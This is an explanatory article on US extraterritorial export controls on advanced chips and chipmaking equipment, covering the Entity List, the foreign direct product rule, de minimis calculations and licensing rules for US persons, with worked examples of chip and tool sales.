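# Extraterritorial semiconductor export controls and how governments copy one another's control tools

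## Export controls and the chip supply chain

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. For most of their history, these controls mostly covered weapons and the means of making them. Since 2019, the United States has applied them to advanced computer chips and the machines that make chips, mainly to keep both from China.

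Governments ordinarily license goods that leave their own territory. That works less well for advanced chips, because no country makes them alone. The United States therefore claims the right to license some goods that foreign companies make abroad and that never enter the United States. It mainly uses the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. In October 2025 China wrote a similar rule for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. These rules raise the questions of how a state can control goods made elsewhere, and whether other governments adopt or reject its methods, and why.

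### Licences, lists and destinations

Most of the vocabulary of export controls is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The controls usually apply to dual-use items, which BIS defines as items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications. (Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles.) For example, a processor that trains a chatbot can also help to model a warhead. The EAR also cover purely commercial goods.

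The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls everything within its jurisdiction "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can require a licence for these items if another part of the rules gives a reason, but many travel without one. *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export. A reexport is the movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, such as when one Shanghai company transfers a machine to another. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another, such as through Malaysia to China, count as going to the final destination.

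These definitions already apply outside the United States, since goods of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Suppose a dealer in Singapore wants to sell a used American etching machine to a Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for foreign traders, sets out the steps. The dealer first looks for the machine on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. (Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classed as EAR99.) The dealer then checks the machine's reasons for control against the destination in the Country Chart, which shows whether a licence is necessary, and looks for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. Finally, the dealer must consider the buyer and the purpose, because either can create a licence requirement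 for goods that would otherwise not need a licence.

A requirement that depends on purpose is an end-use control. This kind grew out of efforts to stop weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* recounts, BIS extended it to items that would help make advanced chips in China. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

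BIS also sorts destinations into country groups, lettered A to E, and refers to these groups in many of its rules. The law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* describes A as the group with the lightest controls and E as the group under comprehensive embargo. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, and China is in its subgroup D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can belong to more than one group, so the letters are not a strict ranking. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists Taiwan in A, B and D, and lists no countries in C.

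In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from the subgroups for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology to country group A:5, which made more licence exceptions available to exporters. By contrast, a November 2026 rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and adds licence requirements for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

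For each licence requirement, BIS announces how it will judge applications. It may review them case by case, or it may start from a presumption of denial, which leaves the applicant to show why the sale should be an exception. Under a policy of denial, it refuses applications, so the licence requirement is in effect a ban. Much of the argument in Washington over how strict the controls on China are concerns these review policies, which the control list does not show.

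### The Entity List

The Entity List is the US list of foreign companies, institutes, government bodies and individuals that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept it since the 1990s, at first for organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction. It took on its present breadth in August 2008, when BIS (2008) opened the list to anyone it had reasonable cause to believe was acting, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS must base that belief on "specific and articulable facts", a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

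Each entry on the Entity List has its own licence requirement and review policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security allows almost no licence exceptions for sales to listed parties. For most entries, the requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including EAR99 goods, so even selling a listed firm an office printer can require an American licence.

A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is added to the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. A listed party may apply for removal, but a single department can block it. These voting rules favour growth, and the list grew from under 1,000 entries in 2019 to roughly 3,300 in March 2025, by Mariani's count in *Export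 Controls Beyond Security*. Kharon, a firm that sells compliance data, counted more than 3,400 that September.

Additions to the Entity List then nearly stopped. Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* attributes the pause to the truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached at Busan in October 2025, after which the Commerce Department held back export control actions affecting China. The truce also froze the Affiliates Rule, a month-old measure that extended listing to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed ones. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule would have covered about 20,000 companies in China alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027.

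Identifying companies by name is unreliable because they can change their names. Koren and Spicher describe one listed firm, Tenco, whose entry BIS had to amend in 2022 and again in 2024 because the firm kept taking new and seemingly unrelated names. A more fundamental limit is that listing a company restricts only goods "subject to the EAR", meaning those over which BIS has jurisdiction. When BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, American suppliers needed licences to sell to it, but a factory in Taiwan could go on making Huawei's chips as long as those chips fell outside the EAR. The Entity List's effect therefore depends on how far American jurisdiction extends over foreign-made goods.

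### Following one chip

Nvidia designs its AI processors largely in the United States, using specialised software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. It has no factory to make them, so the designs go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. For each layer, deposition machines lay down a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it with light, and etching machines cut the pattern in. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest patterns. Many of the other tools come from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data, comes mostly from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. Packaging joins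 the processor and memory, and the finished chip goes to a server maker or a data centre. The consultancy Accenture, quoted by CSIS, estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer.

Here is what each government could license if every one of them kept to its own border:

| Stage | Government | Within its reach | Out of its reach |
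|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Design files, software and technical help sent abroad | The finished chip, when it ships from Taiwan |
| Lithography | Netherlands | ASML machines and parts leaving the country | Chips that foreign factories print with those machines |
| Other tools | United States, Japan | Tools shipped from its own territory | Rival tools shipped from the other country |
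| Memory | South Korea | Memory leaving South Korea | Memory that Korean firms make in their factories in China |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Finished chips leaving Taiwan | Resale from a third country |

When an Nvidia processor leaves Taiwan for China, only Taiwan's authorities are at the border to stop it, although the United States has the strongest wish to do so. The United States could block the export of the design files to Taiwan, but that would cut off Nvidia's customers everywhere, not just those in China.

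Export controls on a tool are most effective when the tool has no substitute. If the Dutch government refuses to export an extreme ultraviolet machine, the buyer has no other supplier. If the US government refuses to export an etching machine, the buyer may simply order one from Japan. Bown (2020) examined this problem in *Export Controls*, when the Trump administration was considering whether to make foreign chipmakers choose between American equipment and Huawei's business. The plan relied on TSMC choosing the equipment. If Japanese and South Korean toolmakers had been able to fill the gap, TSMC could have kept Huawei as a customer and dropped its American suppliers. A study commissioned by the US chip industry's trade association estimated that this outcome would cost tens of billions of dollars in revenue a year. The industry had an incentive to give a high estimate, but the mechanism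 is sound.

Allied governments could close such gaps themselves. CSIS finds that most of them have the legal power to require export licenses for goods that are not on the agreed international lists. Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation lets a member state do so for reasons of public security, and Japan can do so under its 1949 foreign exchange and trade law. The Netherlands and Japan both used these powers to control exports of chipmaking tools in 2023. Until then, common controls were expected to come from an international committee.

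### From CoCom to acting alone

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and six Western European governments put it into effect on January 1, 1950, and most other NATO members and Japan joined later. CoCom was not based on a treaty. According to Bown, its members agreed in secret on three lists. They embargoed goods on the munitions and atomic energy lists, but allowed dual-use goods on the International List to be exported to the Soviet bloc under licence. Every member had a veto. The United States usually wanted a longer list than the Europeans, who lived closer to the Eastern bloc and had more trade to lose.

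CoCom's controls had many gaps. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a *Texas National Security Review* study of its record, counts thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, when members petitioned to sell items they had agreed to control. In the worst known breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

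When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress wanted to add American sanctions to the penalties that Japan and Norway had imposed. The Reagan administration resisted, according to Bown, partly because allies had joined CoCom voluntarily and could leave it.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has operated since 1996 and has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. Members keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Additions to the lists still require consensus, and the founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. Members could therefore never use it to adopt a control aimed at China.

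It is also slow. CSIS reports that opportunities to add an item usually come once a year and that an addition can take up to three years even when nobody objects. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that Russia has obstructed updates to the lists as its relations with the West have worsened.

Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because CoCom also ran on consensus and still maintained a strategic embargo for four decades. Its members were allied against the country under embargo. Even so, Washington was at times frustrated enough with allied enforcement to impose extraterritorial controls on its partners, which caused serious disputes. Such controls therefore predate Wassenaar, but after 1996 Washington could no longer get what it wanted through multilateral agreement at all.

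Congress had not given up on multilateral controls when it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute on which BIS now relies. The act states that controls by one country on widely available goods tend to be less effective, and it requires the government to propose new controls on emerging technologies to the multilateral bodies. If other countries have not adopted a control within three years, officials "may determine" whether national security justifies continuing it alone. Bown reads this clause as meaning that Washington should drop such a control, which is stronger than the wording Bown quotes. The act also authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction", and most of the later expansion came from widening what that phrase covers.

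In January 2020 the US administration announced a unilateral licence requirement for certain AI software that analyses satellite images, for every destination except Canada. In October 2022 BIS created four new control list entries for high-performance chips and related equipment and software, also without multilateral agreement. An American official told Reuters at the time that these controls would lose their effect if other countries did not join.

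## How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign direct product rule depends on how an item was made, so it can cover one that contains no American parts, even in a sale that involves no American company. The rule is section 734.9 of the EAR, within BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. It is a set of rules with a common structure, each of which BIS wrote for particular goods, countries or buyers.

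### Three conditions

Every version of the rule sets conditions on the American input used to make an item and on where or to whom the item is going, and most also cover only certain kinds of item. An item that meets all the conditions of any one version is subject to the EAR, but its seller does not necessarily need a licence, just as with an American product.

The condition on the finished item usually depends on its classification number on the Commerce Control List. Some versions of the rule cover only a few numbers, such as those for advanced AI chips, while others cover any item.

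An item can meet the condition on American input if it is the "direct product" of certain technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024), a chart of the versions then in force, defines this as the immediate product of using the technology or software. Technology here means information, such as blueprints and process recipes, not machines. If a Taiwanese engineer lays out a chip with American design software, the layout is a direct product of that software.

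An item also meets the condition if it comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment that is essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. For example, if Lam Research designs an etching machine in California and sells it to a factory in Taiwan, the machine is the direct product of American technology, so the chips that pass through it meet the condition. In the versions of the rule that matter for chips, this is true whether Lam builds the machine in the United States or in Malaysia. Only one of the hundreds of machines in a chip factory needs to qualify.

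The last condition may refer to a country, a named buyer or a use. It often depends on what the seller knows about the sale. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so not asking doesn't exempt a seller. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

Sellers often lack the facts they need to apply the rule. For example, a distributor cannot tell from a chip which machines made it. BIS has therefore published a model certificate in which a supplier states whether its product would be subject to the EAR if sent to certain destinations or buyers. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence by itself.

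### From military goods to Huawei

Teter dates the first version of the rule to 1959 in *Out of Control*, a 2026 law journal comment critical of the rule's growth. That version survives as the national-security version, which has three narrow conditions. The finished item must be on the control list for national-security reasons. The American technology or software must be sensitive enough to require a written assurance, in which the recipient promises not to pass it, or products made with it, to certain countries. The destination must be in country group D:1, which includes China and Russia, or in one of the embargoed groups. Two similar versions cover satellites and military items.

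These limits explain why Huawei could still get chips from Taiwan after its listing in 2019. A phone processor was an ordinary commercial product, so the national-security version of the rule did not cover it, even though the factory that made it used many American machines.

BIS closed the gap in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs with American equipment or software. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed. In August 2020 BIS dropped the link to Huawei's designs, so standard chips needed a licence too. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a page of guidance for exporters, traces the present licence requirement to the August rule. This version of the rule is named after "footnote 1", the mark BIS gives the Huawei companies on the Entity List.

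The footnote 1 version can apply to any kind of finished item. It also covers a much wider range of American inputs than the 1959 version, including electronics, computer and telecoms technology that is otherwise only lightly controlled. But it applies only if the seller knows that a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary or end user, or if the item will go into, or help to make, any part or equipment that such a company produces, buys or orders. A South Korean memory maker that sells to a contract assembler in China therefore has to consider whose phones the assembler is making. The version also covers unfinished wafers, so a factory cannot avoid it by selling Huawei half-processed silicon for another company to complete.

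Teter considers this the decisive change. Earlier versions of the rule covered products the government had identified as dangerous, while the Huawei version also covers harmless products because of who is buying them.

The method was easy to reuse. In February 2022, BIS (2022) moved the Huawei version and the older ones from separate parts of the regulations into section 734.9. *Export Control Rules on Foreign-Made Goods to Be Amended*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the same rule clarified that the definition of a major component applies to every version. Later that month, BIS announced two versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In October 2022, BIS adapted the Huawei version for Chinese organisations that it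 linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, which are marked with a "footnote 4" on the Entity List. This version works in the same way but adds encryption technology and software to the list of American inputs.

By Teter's count, the Entity List versions of the rule now apply to more than 150 Huawei affiliates, nearly 100 organisations that the US government accuses of supporting China's AI industry, and over a dozen chip factories.

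### Advanced chips and supercomputers

A rule that applies only to named buyers does not cover any buyer that BIS has not yet named. In October 2022, BIS created an advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule that covered sales to anyone in China, but only of powerful chips and the computers and components that contain them.

BIS measures a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

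TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a chip's TPP is its highest result at any bit length. Nvidia's H100 processor can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. In October 2023, BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, just low enough to include the H100's predecessor, the A100, at 4,992. Some chips with a lower TPP also qualify if their performance is high relative to their area.

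The advanced-computing version also covers certain chip designs. Here the "finished item" is the technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for producing a chip. If the company used American design software, the design can be subject to the EAR before any factory has made a chip from it. Without this provision, a Chinese designer could send its plans to a foreign factory and argue that they were entirely Chinese.

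BIS introduced a supercomputer version at the same time. It covers any item, even a cooling pump, if the item meets the condition on American input and the seller knows that someone will use it to design, build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau. The regulations define a supercomputer by its total computing capacity within a given volume, with a threshold of 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations a second) for 64-bit calculations.

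In 2023 BIS extended the advanced-computing version to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and in some cases to companies elsewhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of arms-embargoed countries, including China. BIS made the change to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* rewrote the version again. The advanced-computing version has since covered qualifying chips going to "any location worldwide".

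The AI Diffusion Rule also added a version for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It treated advanced chips in a foreign data centre as the plant and the trained model as the product. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the control list entry for model weights. However, the November rule kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing version, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains.

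Not every sale within this worldwide scope needs a licence. An Nvidia processor shipped from Taiwan to a German university is subject to the EAR, but the buyer may well need no American permission. The wide scope makes later restrictions simpler to write. When BIS decided in November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, foreign-made chips on their way there were already within its jurisdiction, so it only had to add the licence requirement.

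### Machines that contain a chip

China could also make its own advanced chips if it could get the machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) reported that Chinese companies of concern had continued to buy chipmaking tools produced outside the United States. Some of these tools were products of American technology, and others depended on chips that were. BIS created two more versions of the rule in December 2024 to control these tools.

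The equipment version covers a set of advanced tools, including certain etching, deposition and lithography machines, bound for Macau or a D:5 country, whoever the buyer is. The footnote 5 version covers a wider range of tools, including less advanced ones, and many specially designed parts and accessories. At first it applied only to sales involving companies that BIS had marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List because of their actual or potential support for China's production of "advanced-node" chips. Advanced-node logic chips are roughly those of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and later. By April 2026 the text also covered unlisted factories in China that produce advanced-node logic chips or DRAM, the main working memory of computers, so a seller to an unlisted factory needs to know what it makes.

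Both December 2024 versions widen the condition on American input. A machine can still meet the condition through the technology or equipment used to make it. It can now also meet it by containing a component made with qualifying equipment, and a single chip is enough, according to the notes to the rule.

Suppose American engineers design a machine for testing chips, and a packaging company in Malaysia buys one. The company uses it to test microcontrollers from a Taiwanese factory. A South Korean toolmaker puts one of these microcontrollers into the pump controls of an etching machine. The etching machine meets the condition on American input, although three steps separate it from the American design and its maker may never have dealt with an American company.

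The rule reaches almost all modern chipmaking equipment, because this equipment needs chips to run its motors, valves and sensors, and the factories that make those chips commonly use American tools. American tools are even harder to avoid because the definition of chip production includes assembly, packaging and testing as well as fabrication. An American machine at any of these stages can be enough for the rule to apply.

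BIS has also made it difficult to argue that a particular chip is an exception. Based partly on supply-chain data, it says one can presume that any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying tool. It turned this presumption into "Red Flag 26", one of the warning signs that exporters must look into before a sale. If the machine contains a chip, the seller should suspect that it meets the condition. To show otherwise, a toolmaker would have to trace every chip in the machine back through the companies that made, packaged and tested it. Few toolmakers could do this, because they typically buy electronic modules from suppliers that buy the chips from someone else.

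BIS justifies the provision by referring to tools that contain a critical component that could not have been produced without American technology. The regulation does not require the component to be critical, and it does not matter whether the factory could have used a Japanese tester instead. It also sets no minimum value for the component, so a one-dollar chip counts as much as the machine's main processor. The de minimis rule, by contrast, generally depends on the share of controlled American content in an item's value.

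The provision is still limited to chipmaking equipment. BIS states that the footnote 5 version does not apply to a commodity outside the listed equipment categories. Teter is therefore mistaken about footnote 5 in arguing that none of the three Entity List versions limits the finished product, and that a European carmaker could not ship a sedan to a listed company as a result. The footnote 1 and footnote 4 versions do cover any kind of item, so Teter's broader concern about consumer goods is fair. But neither has a provision for items that merely contain a chip, so the car itself would have to be the product of qualifying technology, software or equipment for either version to apply.

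The main versions for the chip industry compare as follows:

| Version | Finished item | American input | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security, 1959 | Items controlled for national-security reasons | Technology or software that requires a written assurance | Group D:1, including China and Russia, and embargoed countries |
| Footnote 1 (Huawei), 2020 | Any item | Electronics, computer and telecoms technology or software, or equipment derived from it | Sales involving a footnote 1 company |
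| Footnote 4, 2022 | Any item | As for footnote 1, plus encryption | Sales involving a footnote 4 company |
| Advanced computing, 2022 | Powerful chips and products containing them | Much the same as for footnote 4 | China at first, worldwide since January 2025 |
| Supercomputer, 2022 | Any item | Much the same as for footnote 4 | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment, 2024 | Specified advanced tools | Certain chip-related technology or software, equipment derived from it, or a component made with that equipment | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |
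| Footnote 5, 2024 | A wider range of tools and parts | Much the same as for chipmaking equipment | Footnote 5 companies and, in the later text, certain advanced chip factories |

### An AI chip from Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes a batch of H100 processors in Taiwan for Nvidia. A Taiwanese distributor sells them to a data-centre company in Japan whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The chips never enter the United States or China.

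The finished item qualifies because its TPP is far above the threshold. The licence requirement would still apply if the distributor first built the chips into servers. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the requirement covers products that contain these chips as well as the chips themselves.

A factory may not know how powerful a customer's chip will be or what it is for. The regulations therefore treat certain advanced logic chips exported by factories and packaging companies as powerful data-centre chips, unless the company can show otherwise by one of the permitted routes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks to help companies do this, and the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes for some chip designers.

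The processors also meet the condition on American input, through both Nvidia's design software and the American machines in TSMC's factory, though either alone would be enough. Since the advanced-computing version of the rule applies worldwide, the shipment to Japan also meets the condition on destination, so the chips are subject to the EAR.

The distributor needs a licence because of the buyer's parent. BIS has required one since November 2023 for advanced chips going to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the companies themselves are. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*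 (2026) confirmed that it had not, but until further notice allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using advanced chips they already had.

Exporters therefore cannot rely on a delivery address alone. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises them to find out who ultimately owns the customer.

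If the buyer's ultimate parent were Japanese, the chips would still be subject to the EAR, but the buyer's ownership would not require the distributor to get a licence. The distributor might need one for another reason, for example if it knew that the data centre would sell a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

The destination country can trigger a licence requirement even when the buyer has no Chinese owner. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires a licence for a sale to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia. The new country requirement would not apply if the company had an American ultimate parent and the exporter met certain reporting conditions.

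A much weaker chip would fall outside the advanced-computing version, but the distributor would still need a licence if the buyer were a Huawei company with a footnote 1 mark, because the footnote 1 version has no performance threshold.

### An etching tool from Singapore

Now suppose a Singaporean company designs and builds an etching machine in Singapore and wants to sell it to a Chinese chip factory with a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. The machine has no American parts, but its control unit contains a microcontroller from Taiwan.

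If the machine is one of the specified advanced tools, the equipment version applies because the machine is going to China. If it is less advanced but still in one of the wider equipment categories, the footnote 5 version applies because of who is buying it. Neither version would cover an item outside these categories, such as an office chair, even if it were going to the same factory.

The microcontroller meets the condition on American input if an American machine, or a foreign machine derived from American technology, helped to make, package or test it. Under Red Flag 26, the toolmaker should presume that one did. If it bought a different microcontroller, the same presumption would apply.

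The machine is therefore subject to the EAR. Under the licence provisions BIS issued in December 2024, the Singaporean company also needs a licence in both cases, assuming Singapore has no equivalent control on the advanced tool.

The seller's country can change this answer. BIS exempts most sales from certain allied countries, including Japan. If a Japanese company shipped the same advanced machine from Japan, the machine would still meet the conditions of the equipment version, but the company would not need an American licence under it. The company would lose the exemption if it shipped from a factory in Singapore, because for advanced tools the exemption depends on where the exporter is. For less advanced tools under footnote 5, BIS also considers where the exporter's parent company is based, so the Japanese company's Singapore factory would need a licence for only one category of equipment,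 while a Singaporean company would need one for many more.

The buyer matters most when the tool is less advanced. If the Chinese factory were on the Entity List without footnote 5 and made only older kinds of chips, the footnote 5 version would not cover the sale, and the machine would be outside American control unless another rule covered it. The footnote also does not currently pass to an unlisted subsidiary just because a footnote 5 company owns half of it, since the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended the Affiliates Rule. The footnote 5 version could still cover the subsidiary if its own factory makes advanced-node logic chips or DRAM. None of this would matter for one of the specified advanced tools, because the equipment version covers any buyer in China.

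Once a machine is in China, passing it to a different factory is an in-country transfer and may need its own licence. Moving it from a warehouse to its intended factory is not an in-country transfer, because neither the user nor the use has changed.

BIS reviews some licence applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Under the footnote 5 requirement, it does this by default if a foreign-made tool that needs no American licence can perform the same function, although a company's entry on the Entity List can set a different policy. If the Chinese factory could buy a similar etching machine from a Japanese company in Japan, the Singaporean company could cite this in its application.

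## Controls based on content, people, ownership and computing use

The foreign direct product rule covered the Singaporean etching machine even though the machine had no American parts. Other American rules apply to foreign sales because of what is inside the product, who works on it, who owns the buyer, or what a data centre does with its chips. BIS wrote several of these rules to close gaps in earlier ones, so they overlap. If one rule does not apply, a seller still has to check the others.

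### American parts in foreign products

The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR when controlled American content makes up too much of its value. BIS sets out the calculation:

percentage = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

If the percentage is at or below the threshold, this rule does not bring the item under the EAR. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for the embargoed countries in group E. For a few kinds of product, it is zero.

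Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a company adds up only the American content that would need a licence, or in most cases a licence exception, to be sent to the finished product's destination country. The total can therefore change with the destination. EAR99 content, for example, counts for North Korea (except food and medicine) but not for China.

Suppose the Singaporean company redesigns its etching machine and now buys $2.5 million of parts from the United States for each one. Parts worth $1.6 million would need a licence for China, and the other $0.9 million consists of EAR99 goods, such as brackets and cables. The finished machine is worth $10 million.

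| Sale | Controlled American content | Percentage | Threshold | Subject to the EAR under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version to China | $1.6 million | 16% | 25% | No |
| Ordinary version to North Korea | $2.5 million | 25% | 10% | Yes |
| Advanced version to China, with one $20 American chip and no other American parts | $20 | 0.0002% | 0% | Yes |

The last row assumes that the machine is one of the advanced tools for which BIS set a zero threshold in December 2024. BIS created the equipment and footnote 5 versions of the foreign direct product rule at the same time. The zero threshold probably covers few machines that those versions don't already cover, since a chip made in America was almost certainly made with American equipment. But it makes the case easier to prove, because nobody has to trace which equipment made the chip.

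Other zero thresholds are older. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* includes one for powerful computers containing certain American semiconductors and bound for certain countries. In 2023 BIS added one for some lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, but it does not apply if the exporting country has its own export control on the machine. According to a footnote, Japan added immersion lithography equipment, which projects the circuit pattern through a layer of water, to its control list in July 2023. The threshold gives an allied government a reason to adopt its own control, since its companies then deal with their own licensing office instead of the American one.

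A foreign manufacturer has to know the classification number and fair market value of each American part, whether the part needs a licence for the destination, and the fair market value of the finished product. BIS does not let companies depreciate these values, and they can use projected values only if their records support them. A correct calculation can go out of date. If competition pushes the price of the etching machine down to $6 million, the same $1.6 million of parts makes up 26.7 percent of its value, and the ordinary version becomes subject to the EAR when shipped to China. The percentage can also rise if BIS adds one of the machine's parts to the control list.

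The calculation depends on the destination country, so a part that needs a licence only because the buyer is on the Entity List generally does not count. This is one reason foreign companies could keep supplying Huawei with products containing American parts after May 2019.

The rule is hardest to apply when it is unclear whether a product is foreign-made, because the de minimis calculation is available only for foreign-made items. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, argued that ion implanters it had partly assembled abroad were of foreign origin. (These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.) BIS rejected the argument and imposed a record penalty. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS's position is that assembly in another country does not by itself make American goods foreign. Their origin depends on how much of the content is foreign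 and did not ship from the United States, but BIS did not specify how much is enough. A company with factories in several countries could therefore calculate its percentage correctly for a product that does not qualify for the de minimis rule.

### Americans who work for Chinese chip factories

When BIS introduced its chip controls in October 2022, a foreign tool with few American parts could be outside the EAR. BIS could not require a licence for such a tool, so it required one for Americans who delivered or repaired it. It did this by extending section 744.6 of the EAR, which already restricted Americans from helping foreign weapons programmes.

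A "US person" is an American citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status, anywhere in the world. The term also covers companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A foreign subsidiary with its own legal identity is not a US person, but its American employees are. The restriction therefore applies to an American engineer who has lived in Seoul for 20 years, whoever the employer is.

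Under the October 2022 rule, a US person needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China with items not subject to the EAR. The rule covered factories that made advanced-node logic chips, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM with features of 18 nanometres or less. BIS soon explained that "support" meant authorising an item's shipment, delivering it, or servicing it. Clerical work, such as preparing invoices, did not count.

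The rule immediately affected staffing. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule required, although its machines were Dutch and most of its engineers were not American. A company could often replace an American with a colleague of another nationality. Chinese companies had more to lose, since several employed senior executives and engineers with American passports.

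A year later, BIS revised the limits in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It extended them from China and Macau to the other arms-embargoed countries, and exempted most individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in country groups A:5 and A:6, which contain allies and some other partners. The exemption is not available if a Chinese company owns most of the employer. The effect is as follows for three American engineers who each want to service a Japanese tool, not subject to the EAR, at an advanced factory in Shanghai:

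- The first works for the toolmaker in Tokyo and does not need a licence, because Japan is in group A:5.
- The second works for an independent repair company with headquarters in Malaysia, which is in neither group, and needs a licence.
- The third works for a Chinese toolmaker and also needs one. BIS would probably refuse it.

The exemption covers only individuals. If an American company did the same work itself, the company would need a licence.

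An employer has to find out the citizenship and residence status of everyone who might approve, deliver or service an order, including managers. This can be awkward because some people have a second nationality they have never told their employer about, and a permanent resident may carry only a foreign passport. In many countries, discrimination law also limits what an employer can ask or how it can use the answer.

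It also has to find out what the factory makes. Some Chinese sites have an advanced production line next to an older one, and the factory has little reason to tell a visiting engineer which products its tools will make. BIS anticipated this problem, so a US person who knows that a factory makes chips, but not whether they are advanced, still needs a licence for items that match the chipmaking entries on the Commerce Control List. For other items, the person needs a licence only if they know the factory is advanced.

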